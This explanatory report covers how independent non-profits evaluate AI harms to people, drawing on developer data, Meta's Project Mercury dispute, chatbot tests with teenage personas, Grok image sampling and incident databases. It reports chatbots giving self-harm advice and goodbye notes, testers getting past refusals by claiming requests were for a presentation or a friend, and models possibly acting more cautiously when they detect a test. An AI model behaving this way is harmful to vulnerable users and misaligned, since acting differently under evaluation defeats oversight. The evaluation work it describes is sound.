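# Independent non-profit bodies that produce evidence of AI harms to people, and how they are governed

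## What is an independent evaluation body, and why not rely on developers' own evidence?

An independent evaluation body examines products it neither makes nor sells, and the maker cannot control its findings. In artificial intelligence, such bodies study systems that people already use, such as chatbots, image generators, hiring software and talking toys, to find out whether they harm people. For example, a chatbot might give a teenager advice on self-harm, an app might turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image, or a scoring system might reject an applicant because of her race. The companies that build these systems study them too, often with much better data. An outside body has to work out how to learn what a system does to people without the company's help, and how to give the public a reason to believe its findings.

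A Los Angeles case shows that companies can have information about harm that outsiders lack. In 2026 a jury there found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Fortune (2026) put her award at $6 million. Meta's apps and Google's YouTube use machine learning to choose much of what each person sees next. While the harm was going on, KGM knew how she felt, but not necessarily whether an app was the reason. Her parents or a doctor saw only one child. A researcher with a test account could have recorded what the apps recommend to a thirteen-year-old, but could not have learned from it how any real thirteen-year-old slept. Only the companies had records of what their young users watched and when, and could compare those records with survey answers from the same people.

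### The basic terms

The firm that builds a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is its *developer*. A company that uses the model on people, such as a toy maker that puts it inside a teddy bear, is a *deployer*. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

A *hazard* is a property or behaviour that could cause harm. If the bear will explain to a child how to light a match, that is a hazard even if no child ever asks. *Harm* is damage that has happened to a person, such as a burned hand, lost money, a lost opportunity or a violated right. An *incident* is a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A parent's report of a burn becomes an incident once a database records it, even if the bear turns out to have played no part in the fire.

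An *evaluation* is a test or study of how a system behaves or of what its use does to people. An evaluation might ask the bear two hundred questions about fire, which can only reveal hazards, or follow two hundred families for a year, which can show harm. An *audit* is an evaluation against a stated standard, claim or law, and it ends in a conclusion, such as whether the bear meets the toy-safety rule. A *technology assessment* is a broader study, made for the public or a legislature, of a technology's effects and the policy choices it raises, such as whether the law should allow talking toys for small children at all.

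People in the field use several of these words interchangeably. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that this confusion contributes to mismatched expectations. One of Bogen's examples is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while a check on one particular safeguard may work best with specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that has done only the narrow check can still truthfully say that it red-teamed its product.

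### Who controls the work, and who does it

Independence depends mostly on who controls the inquiry. Bogen asks whether the developer or deployer decides which systems an inquiry covers, which questions investigators may ask, and whether anyone outside sees the findings. In first-party work, the company examines itself and decides all of this. In contracted work, it hires an outside firm, which brings its own staff and reputation but works within terms the company has agreed to. In fully independent work, nobody at the company can narrow the question, soften the wording or stop publication.

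Bogen finds every degree of independence useful. Self-assessment can be the most thorough because insiders have direct access, and it produces documents for later scrutiny. A reasonably disinterested outsider can give others confidence that a company has met expectations. Work free of any constraint on scope or wording creates the outside pressure to prioritize a risk.

The outsiders include government institutes, newsrooms and commercial auditors. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can negotiate access to models before release, but ministers set their priorities and can change them. Newsrooms can protect a source and publish fast, but their stories seldom include a protocol that another team could repeat. Commercial auditors have trained staff and professional rules, but the company they examine normally pays their fee. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI policy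 chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the few people qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

Universities have research methods and a degree of job security, and their work can carry weight in court. When New Mexico's attorney general took Meta to trial, two key witnesses, Damon McCoy and former Meta executive Arturo Béjar, came from a New York University research centre that McCoy co-founded. According to NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), an earlier study of Instagram that the two had written with a colleague also came up at the trial, which ended in a $375 million verdict. The state also had evidence from its own investigators, who had set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl that soon filled with images and solicitations from abusers. Outside evaluators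 sometimes learned where to look while working at a technology company, as Béjar did.

Non-profits have no shareholders and can study subjects that nobody would pay an auditor to examine. But non-profit status means only that no owner takes the surplus. It doesn't determine who funds the organisation, who appoints its board or who may edit a report before publication. An AI developer can also be a non-profit, as OpenAI was when it began. School districts suing several social media companies allege that the platforms tried to pay child-focused organisations to publicly defend the safety of their products, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). If that is right, the companies valued the non-profit label because the public assumes it means independence.

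Not every non-profit in the field conducts evaluations, either. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes outside audits and works on standards for them, but has no plans to conduct any. According to Kahn, its funders include an insurer of AI risks and current and former non-executive staff of AI companies. Those gifts don't show that anyone steers AVERI's conclusions, but readers need to know about them and can't learn of them from the label "non-profit".

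### What developers can see

Developers hold three kinds of evidence that outsiders mostly lack. Usage logs record what people typed or watched and how the system responded. Users also report problems directly to the company; in an internal Meta message from 2020, a staff member described getting "a ton" of child abuse reports within 24 hours. And a developer can run experiments on its own product, changing a feature for some randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else. Developers can also link survey answers to usage data, as Meta did in 2018 when it surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users about their habits and matched the answers to a month of their activity on the site. An outside survey team has only the answers, unless users donate their data or a law gives it access to the company's records.

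On October 27, 2025, OpenAI gave a rare public view of its logs in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives the base as more than 800 million weekly users, so the head counts below are minimums for the stated percentages.

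| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows can't be added to get a total, because one person can show more than one sign. The table covers between about 1.2 million people, if the signs overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. OpenAI calls these conversations "extremely rare", which is true as a share of traffic, but they involve more people each week than live in many large cities.

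Rare conditions are hard to count accurately. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. These error rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms in order to catch a useful fraction of unsafe conversations. It did not publish its detector's error rates or explain whether its percentages correct for them, and it warned that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

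Even a perfect count would not show how ChatGPT affected the people counted. Some people turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis, much as callers to a suicide hotline are more likely than other people to be suicidal, though the hotline didn't cause it. Some may get worse through long conversations with a chatbot that agrees with them. Others may have put off hurting themselves because of what it told them. The 0.15% would include all three groups. Telling them apart requires comparing users with similar people who did not use the product, or with themselves before they started, and some record of what happened after the conversation ended. A weekly percentage provides neither. It also doesn't show whether next week's 1.2 million are the same people, so the number affected over a year could be far larger.

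OpenAI also published test results, which show how much a developer controls when it evaluates itself. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, its automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 model as 92% compliant with the behaviour the company wants, against 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied the update, says the company built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Choosing questions that the old model gets wrong lowers the old model's score, so some of the gap may come from that choice. OpenAI acknowledges that error rates on hard cases do not describe ordinary use.

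More than 170 outside clinicians also helped, by writing ideal answers or rating the system's replies. In their ratings, the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers on mental health than GPT-4o, an older model. Any two experts agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is somewhat imprecise. Their work makes the results more credible than an automated score alone would, but the study is still not independent, because OpenAI defined the categories, ran the programme and published the results.

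### Project Mercury

Meta's experience with one study is the best-documented reason to doubt that developers should be left to do the research and publish it, even if they have the best data. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a November court filing by lawyers for US school districts, describes what happened and quotes internal documents that Meta had to hand over during the lawsuit.

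In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to find out how Facebook and Instagram affect people's lives. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using both apps for a month while a comparison group carried on as normal. The survey firm Nielsen would work on it under contract, and the data would combine surveys, the apps' logs and usage records from people's phones. Random assignment addresses the problem with OpenAI's percentages. If chance decides who quits, a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the kind of person who uses the product. Staff thought their design was much better than the outside research of the time.

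In an initial pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. Meta then stopped the project, saying that bad press about the company had influenced participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could account for the whole effect, and another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". One worried that a leak would make Meta look like a tobacco company withholding its own research. The results stayed unpublished despite Nielsen's involvement. Contracted research has this weakness in general, because the client can cancel it.

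Meta disputes this reading. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company ended the study because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". His fuller explanation was about expectation effects, which arise because participants know they have quit Facebook, and those who believe it is bad for them may report feeling better simply because they expect to. LegalReader quotes Stone as saying that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome this problem, and that the study ended because it could not.

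The objection has scientific merit, since a one-week pilot based on self-reported feelings is modest evidence. The lawyers' passage on Project Mercury doesn't give the number of participants, their ages or the size of the effect. Stone's account is therefore a reasonable argument for redesigning the study, but a much weaker one for keeping the result private. Fast Company reported Stone as saying that the finding confirmed other public research showing the same effect. Those outside researchers faced the same difficulty with expectations and published anyway, which let others judge how much it mattered.

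The lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether the company could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered "No". Meta's surveys of teenagers support the accusation better than Project Mercury, whose participants the lawyers describe only as people who stopped using Facebook. In a 2019 survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17, one in five said the app made them feel worse about themselves. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure a link with hours of use, but it casts doubt on Meta's unqualified answer.

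All of this comes from opponents in a lawsuit, who chose the quotations, and in November 2025 the underlying documents were not public. Later events have not settled why Meta stopped the study. After a hearing in January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to throw out one Kentucky district's claims (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). Such a ruling lets a case go to trial without deciding who is right. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle related claims by 47 states, which ended the states' trial (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) takes its slightly lower figure from court records.

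### Quieter ways for evidence to go missing

A company can leave the public with the wrong impression without burying a study, because it also chooses which figures to release. The plaintiffs' *Omnibus Opposition* compares two of Meta's figures on suicide and self-injury. In a public report, Meta estimated that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on the subject. In an internal 2021 survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% said they had come across suicide or self-harm on the platform in the past week, as did 8.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds.

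Both numbers could be accurate, although the lawyers treat the public figure as misleading. If one post in 2,000 breaks the rules, someone who scrolls past 140 randomly chosen posts in a week has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does. The survey probably also counted material that the rules allow. A parent wants to know the chance that a child will see such material, but the share of all posts doesn't measure that and is much smaller. OpenAI, to its credit, published the shares of both users and messages.

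Some research never starts. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in written answers that company lawyers reviewed all research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. By his account, reviewers sometimes ruled out whole studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know what the data showed. Yuan (2026) reported a similar accusation by another former researcher in *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*. Companies have a reason to avoid such research, since a finding of harm obliges them to act or later explain why they didn't, and they might have to hand it over in a lawsuit.

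Outside criticism can make developers more reluctant to publish evidence of harm. A Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because a famous leak had shown how others would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The argument is self-serving, but it has some merit. OpenAI chose to publish its October figures, and some of the coverage led with a million people discussing suicide. A rival that had collected no such figures would have avoided that coverage.

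### The case for developer evidence

Developers' evidence is still needed, and some questions can't be answered without it, most clearly those that require very large samples. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a random sample of 10,000 ChatGPT users would include about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and chance alone could easily make that three or twelve. Researchers running an outside survey of ordinary size therefore couldn't tell whether a new model had cut the problem by a third, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can.

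Developers also work quickly. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 on August 15. Within about ten weeks, it had changed the model, checked the effect in live traffic and reported that the October update's rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm was an estimated 65% lower than the August version's. An outside team would have needed much of that time to recruit participants.

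Sharing conversations with outside evaluators also creates a privacy risk. Conversations about suicide or delusions are among the most intimate records a company can hold, and the people who wrote them did not write for researchers. Each extra organisation with a copy is another place from which they can leak. A developer can count such conversations without sharing them, but outsiders need a way to check the count without exposing the users.

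Internal research also leaves the trail of documents that Bogen describes. The strongest evidence against Meta came from its own staff, who had asked good questions and recorded the answers. But such documents can take a long time to reach anyone outside the company. Meta had the result of its pilot in September 2020, but the public didn't learn of it until November 2025.

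## What can be learned by testing an AI product from outside?

Outsiders can find out how an AI product behaves without waiting for a lawsuit. Anyone can open an account, type what a worried fifteen-year-old might type, and keep a record of the reply. Researchers call this *black-box access*, meaning that they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but nothing more. They can use it to find hazards and, with some care, to estimate how often a product fails on a particular kind of request. It doesn't show how many people make such requests or what happens to them afterwards.

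### Running a test

A tester first has to choose a harm and define it narrowly enough that two people would recognise the same failure. "Unsafe for children" is too vague, but a reader can check a transcript for "offers no route to help when a user discloses suicidal thoughts". Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families and gets some of its funding for AI testing from AI companies, keeps a short list of severe harms for this purpose. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the list includes self-harm, disordered eating and the sexual exploitation of minors.

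Next, testers invent the users and write their messages. Each test user, or persona, has an age, a situation and a way of writing, ideally based on real people. Common Sense Media uses real conversations between children as one source. A good set of messages also includes some that need only an ordinary answer, because a chatbot that replied to everything with a helpline number would get a perfect score if every message described a crisis.

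Testers then decide where to send the messages. The cheapest route is the API, a connection that lets software query the model without opening the app. But the app a teenager opens also includes hidden instructions, filters, crisis messages, memory of earlier chats, and parental controls. Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, warns in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that testers who leave these out may score "a version of the product no teen has ever used". Common Sense Media's staff open accounts set to a particular age and hold the conversations themselves. A full assessment done this way can take weeks.

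Chatbot replies are partly random, so testers send the same message many times. Testers also hold long conversations, because each reply depends on the earlier messages and a safeguard that works on the first message may fail on the thirtieth.

Finally, people score the replies against a rubric, which defines in writing what counts as a failure and gives examples of borderline cases. At least two raters should score the same replies without seeing each other's marks, and the testers should publish how often they agreed. Raw agreement can mislead when raters call most replies safe. Two raters who each marked a random 10% of replies as harmful, without reading any, would still agree on 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the same two raters had agreed on 91%, kappa would be (91 −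 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The clinicians in OpenAI's study, who agreed 71% to 77% of the time, would have had a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if each found half the replies acceptable.

### Paired tests

To find out whether a product treats some people worse than others, testers send it two versions of the same request that differ in only one detail about the user, such as name, age or sex. They also hold constant anything else that might affect the answer. An overall failure rate doesn't show these differences in treatment.

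Suppose testers submit 400 pairs of rental applications to screening software. The applications in each pair are identical except that one applicant's name is common among white Americans and the other's among Black Americans. In 360 pairs, both applicants get the same result. In 30, the software accepts only the applicant with the white-sounding name, and in 10 it accepts only the other. Only the 40 split pairs can show the direction of any bias. If the names made no difference, each of those pairs should be equally likely to favor either applicant, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10, in either direction, would happen about once in 450 tests. Random variation in the software's answers would produce more split pairs, but it should add to both sides equally.

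Changing only one trait is difficult. A first name can also suggest age or social class, so careful testers use several names for each group.

Age is easier to vary because it is an account setting. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* assessed the AI answers in Google's search engine between May and July 2026, using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, and found no meaningful difference in how the product behaved. Without an adult account for comparison, the test can't establish whether Google adjusts its AI answers for minors at all. However, some replies gave these accounts hangover tips and offered to have remedies delivered, which suggests that Google doesn't adjust them much.

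### How many conversations are enough?

Testers who find no failures still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

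A product that handles 300 test conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At a 1% failure rate, ChatGPT would mishandle 12,000 of their conversations, even if each person had only one. Lowering the upper bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations without a failure. Common Sense Media's standard is lower. It wants a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and about 60 tests in a row without a miss would support that.

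The formula requires independent tests. Sending one message 300 times bounds the failure rate for that message but gives little information about how the product would respond to a different message from a teenager.

### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, used both ChatGPT accounts and the API for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds. "Bridget" was depressed and suicidal, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. Through each account, the researchers put 20 prepared prompts to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in up to two hours of conversation.

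Within two minutes ChatGPT had told Bridget how to cut herself "safely", and after 72 minutes it had written goodbye notes. When it refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by saying it was "for a presentation" or "for a friend". They also found that ChatGPT did not verify a new user's age or a parent's consent. The Associated Press (2025) reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, which was a useful independent check. OpenAI responded that it was still working on how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations, but did not directly address the findings.

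The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, meaning that the reply could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

A sample of 1,200 sounds large. If the replies were independent, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 3 percentage points either way. But the Center also reports that only 36 of the 60 prompts ever drew a harmful reply through the API. All 638 harmful replies must therefore have come from those 36 prompts, which failed 89% of the time on average, while the other 24 never failed in 20 attempts. The outcome depended mostly on the prompt, so repeating the same prompts adds little information. With the prompts as the unit of analysis, the margin grows to between 11 and 13 points. (The 24 clean prompts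 aren't proven safe either. By the 3/*n* rule, each could still fail up to about 15% of the time.)

The 60 prompts aren't a random sample of what troubled teenagers type, though even the wider margin is calculated as if they were. They range from a question about whether skin-picking slows healing to a request for a diet plan that includes days without food. A different mix would have raised or lowered the 53%.

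The API calls also bypassed the teenagers' accounts, and most of the prompts don't mention an age, so the 53% mainly describes how GPT-4o answered users in general. The evidence about 13-year-olds comes from the three long conversations, where 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) drew a harmful answer, a higher rate than through the API. The Center suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make ChatGPT more compliant. The rate may also have been higher because the long conversations had a history and the researchers could push past a refusal.

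The Center did more to check its scoring than many testers do, but less than it could have. A second researcher checked the first one's labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Checking someone's labels is easier than labelling from scratch, but it tends to produce more agreement. In its account of its methods, the Center does not say how often the researchers disagreed.

### Four chatbots and thirteen conditions

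Common Sense Media worked more slowly, testing chatbots with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab over four months and thousands of exchanges, according to Klein (2025) in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*. The lab's psychiatrists based the scenarios on their experience with patients. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The testers used teen accounts where they could, but Claude had no teen protections to turn on because its terms exclude under-18s.

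The raters judged the chatbots by the duty of care they would apply to a person, asking whether the user could be in danger and what reasonable steps would help to prevent it. All four chatbots did fairly well when a single message stated the problem outright, and usually offered crisis resources. They did much worse in longer conversations, where the signs came out gradually. ChatGPT suggested mental health resources when a tester mentioned cutting, but pointed to three products from a pharmacy chain when the tester wrote instead of "scratching" to cope, which had left scars. Gemini responded enthusiastically to a user who described a personal crystal ball and messages that nobody else received. Meta AI recognised vomiting after meals as a possible sign of an eating disorder, then dropped the subject once the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better than the others at connecting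 scattered signs, but the testers still rated the whole category an "unacceptable" risk and advised teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support.

The gap between short and long conversations could explain why a company's tests and an outsider's disagree even when both are accurate. However, the short tests used explicit statements and the long ones used hints, so the conversations differed in wording as well as length. In the scratching example, the wording may have mattered more. A paired test could separate the two effects by sending the same explicit sentence as the first message in one conversation and the thirtieth in another.

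The assessment's main findings also describe patterns, illustrated with conversations, but don't give rates. A parent can learn from the crystal ball conversation that Gemini sometimes encourages a delusion, but not whether it does so one time in three or one in 300. Common Sense Media's later work on Google does give rates. For each of Google's two AI features, its testers identified 214 messages that clearly called for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of the results page, gave one 58% of the time, and AI Mode, the chatbot version, did so 77% of the time.

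Meta replied that the testing came before it introduced important updates. OpenAI said the assessment didn't reflect safeguards such as localised crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Klein's request for comment. OpenAI is partly right, since the assessment explicitly left out parental notification. But it can't easily dismiss the results as out of date, because the testers say the version of ChatGPT they used dates from October 27, 2025, the day OpenAI announced its mental health improvements.

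### Estimating Grok's output from a sample

For its work on Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, the Center sampled images that Grok had already made for real users instead of inventing prompts. In late December 2025, X users had begun asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

It drew 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts, so anyone can calculate the sampling error. The share of sexualized images in the sample, *p*, multiplied by the total number of images gives the estimated number of sexualized images. The standard error of the share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard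 error.

| | Count in sample of 20,000 | Scaled to about 4.62 million | 95% sampling margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexualised images | 12,995 (65%) | 3,002,712 | ± 31,000 (1%) |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 (0.5%) | 23,338 | ± 4,500 (19%) |

The first estimate is very precise. The second is less precise because it depends on only 101 images, but sampling error alone is unlikely to put the true figure below about 19,000.

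Mistakes in sorting the images could distort the estimate more than chance variation in the sample. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other images as a sexualised child, it would add about 20 false cases to the sample, a fifth of the 101 cases counted. Human reviewers checking the flagged images would catch most of these, but they would not find real cases the classifier had missed.

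The definition of a sexualized image matters even more. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the Center counted people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so some ordinary beach pictures would qualify. Their own estimate for The New York Times covered only women. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and arrived at a conservative 41%, or 1.8 million images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of a sample that mostly predates the peak (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). With samples this large, chance can't explain differences of 12 or 24 points. The three teams counted different things, partly on different days. They agree that the images numbered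 in the millions or made up around half of Grok's output, which is enough for a regulator to act on.

None of these counts measures consent. SpaceDaily pointed out that the Center's report did not say how many of the people pictured had agreed to it. An AI-written entry in the OECD's international database of incidents, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), still described all 3 million images as non-consensual.

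X and its owner xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues, though X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. X had already limited image generation to some paying users on January 8, and it later barred users from asking its public Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still privately make sexual images that outsiders can't sample.

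### Objections from companies and others

eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reports that Google called the prompts in the 2026 search assessment "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that don't reflect how people search. That is a good objection to any claim about how often children meet bad answers, which the test didn't measure, but it is a weaker defence of the product. Common Sense Media puts Google's traffic at about 14 billion searches a day, so people would make even a one-in-a-million type of query about 14,000 times a day. People in distress also often express themselves ambiguously, and AI Overviews responded appropriately to 71% of explicit suicidal statements but only about half of the indirect ones.

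Testers can do a lot to answer the charge of cherry-picking by choosing their prompts before they start, including ordinary requests, and publishing everything, as the Center did with its 60 prompts. Its long conversations are harder to defend against that charge. When ChatGPT proposed a next step, the researchers accepted if they thought it might lead to new harmful content. That is a sensible way to look for hazards, but "within two minutes" can't be taken as a typical teenager's experience.

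Google also said it couldn't reproduce many of the results. Failing to reproduce a single example is weak evidence against it when a system's output varies from one run to the next. An error that occurs in 10% of runs will be missed in ten attempts about 35% of the time. To rebut the results, Google would have to repeat the whole set and report a different rate.

The product may also have changed by the time an assessment comes out, as Torney concedes. Google indicated before publication that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media had not verified them. Testers can record dates and versions, repeat the test after an update, and hold back some prompts so that a company can't pass by patching only the published ones. Old results can still be relevant. The crystal ball scenario that Gemini failed in 2025 was public by November of that year, and when testers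 tried a similar sequence on AI Overviews in mid-2026, the replies again expressed no concern.

A system may behave differently when it is being tested. Language models can sometimes detect that a conversation is artificial, and a developer could spot testers by their accounts or by the same message arriving twenty times. If a model responds more cautiously when it detects a test, the failures that testers find are a minimum, and finding none is much weaker evidence of safety, because the 3/*n* bound then applies only to behaviour under test. A model may also respond less cautiously to testers than to a child in danger, if it treats a persona as fiction or accepts that a question really is for a presentation. Testers can make detection harder by using ordinary accounts, realistic spelling and varied timing. They can also run a paired test in which half the messages look natural and half look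 like a benchmark, and compare the failure rates.

The hardest objection to product tests is that they don't show whether a bad reply injures anyone. For a reply to cause harm, a real teenager has to send something like the test message, get a similar answer, and then do something they would not otherwise have done. A product test covers only the second of these steps. Common Sense Media says its 2025 assessment did not evaluate long-term outcomes or real-world effects on teenagers' mental health, among other things. Much of what ChatGPT told Brad about hiding drunkenness at school is probably on the web already, and testers could check by running the same questions through a plain search engine. They would not find a goodbye letter written for one particular girl's parents. But more prompts cannot show whether such a letter makes a suicide attempt more likely, because that depends on how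 people respond to it.

Some outputs lead almost directly to harm. AI Overviews and AI Mode at times sent users with eating disorders to a helpline that has been disconnected since 2023, and anyone who called it got no help. Grok's sexualised pictures of real people may be harms in themselves, because posting such a picture without the person's agreement violates their rights. But a picture doesn't show whether the person agreed, so counting these violations would mean finding the people shown and asking them.

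## How can harm to real people be measured without the developer?

To measure harm, researchers have to find people an AI system may have affected, learn what happened to them, and estimate what would have happened without the system. Most evidence available to outsiders lacks the comparison needed for that estimate.

The table ranks the main sources of evidence from weakest to strongest for showing that a system caused a harm. The order would be different for other purposes, such as detecting rare harms. A randomised trial would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in a million, but a single coroner's file might reveal it.

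| Source | What it can show | Main bias | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Someone says this kind of harm has happened | Journalists pick striking cases | Low, mostly editors' time |
| Case series | How a harm develops in patients whom clinicians have examined | Covers only people who reach a clinic | Clinicians' time and access to patient files |
| Surveys | How many people report a use or an experience | Wording, memory and who agrees to answer | Large samples for rare harms |
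| Donated chat logs | What the person and the chatbot wrote | Donors already believe it harmed them | Recruitment, privacy work and labelling |
| Official and court records | How a system treated people, or what a company knew | Someone chose what to record and release | Months or years of legal effort |
| Cohort studies | Whether harm follows use | Users differ from non-users to begin with | Years of follow-up |
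| Natural experiments | Whether harm changes when access changes | Something else may change at the same time | Low if the data exist, but suitable events are rare |
| Randomised trials | The average effect of an assigned product | Short, and limited to volunteers at low risk | Payments, staff and control over the product |

### Incident databases

Incident reports take little effort to produce because journalists have already done most of the work. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot's wrong answer normally doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it,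 but the database includes near misses, such as a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee stops the victim from sending the money. Editors add later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing record. They don't decide whether an allegation is true.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on the events that involve AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Other software looks for duplicates.

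Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. They searched both for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025 in the OECD's data, but only four cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. One likely reason for the drop is that the monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, so an article about a lawsuit months later can become a new incident.

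The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. Six described individual cases, three reported product tests, and three covered wider patterns, including OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The total for 2025 is six if a researcher counts individual cases, 12 if they count entries, and as many as 110,025 if they count all the instances those entries might cover.

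Even a clean count would not be a rate. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use of a product triples while it becomes 40% safer per use, recorded incidents rise by 80% with no change in reporting. The share of harms that gets recorded is also small and uneven. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise the AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to pick up the report and judge it in scope. If half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, the database would contain one in 64. A shocking chatbot reply in English passes easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear.

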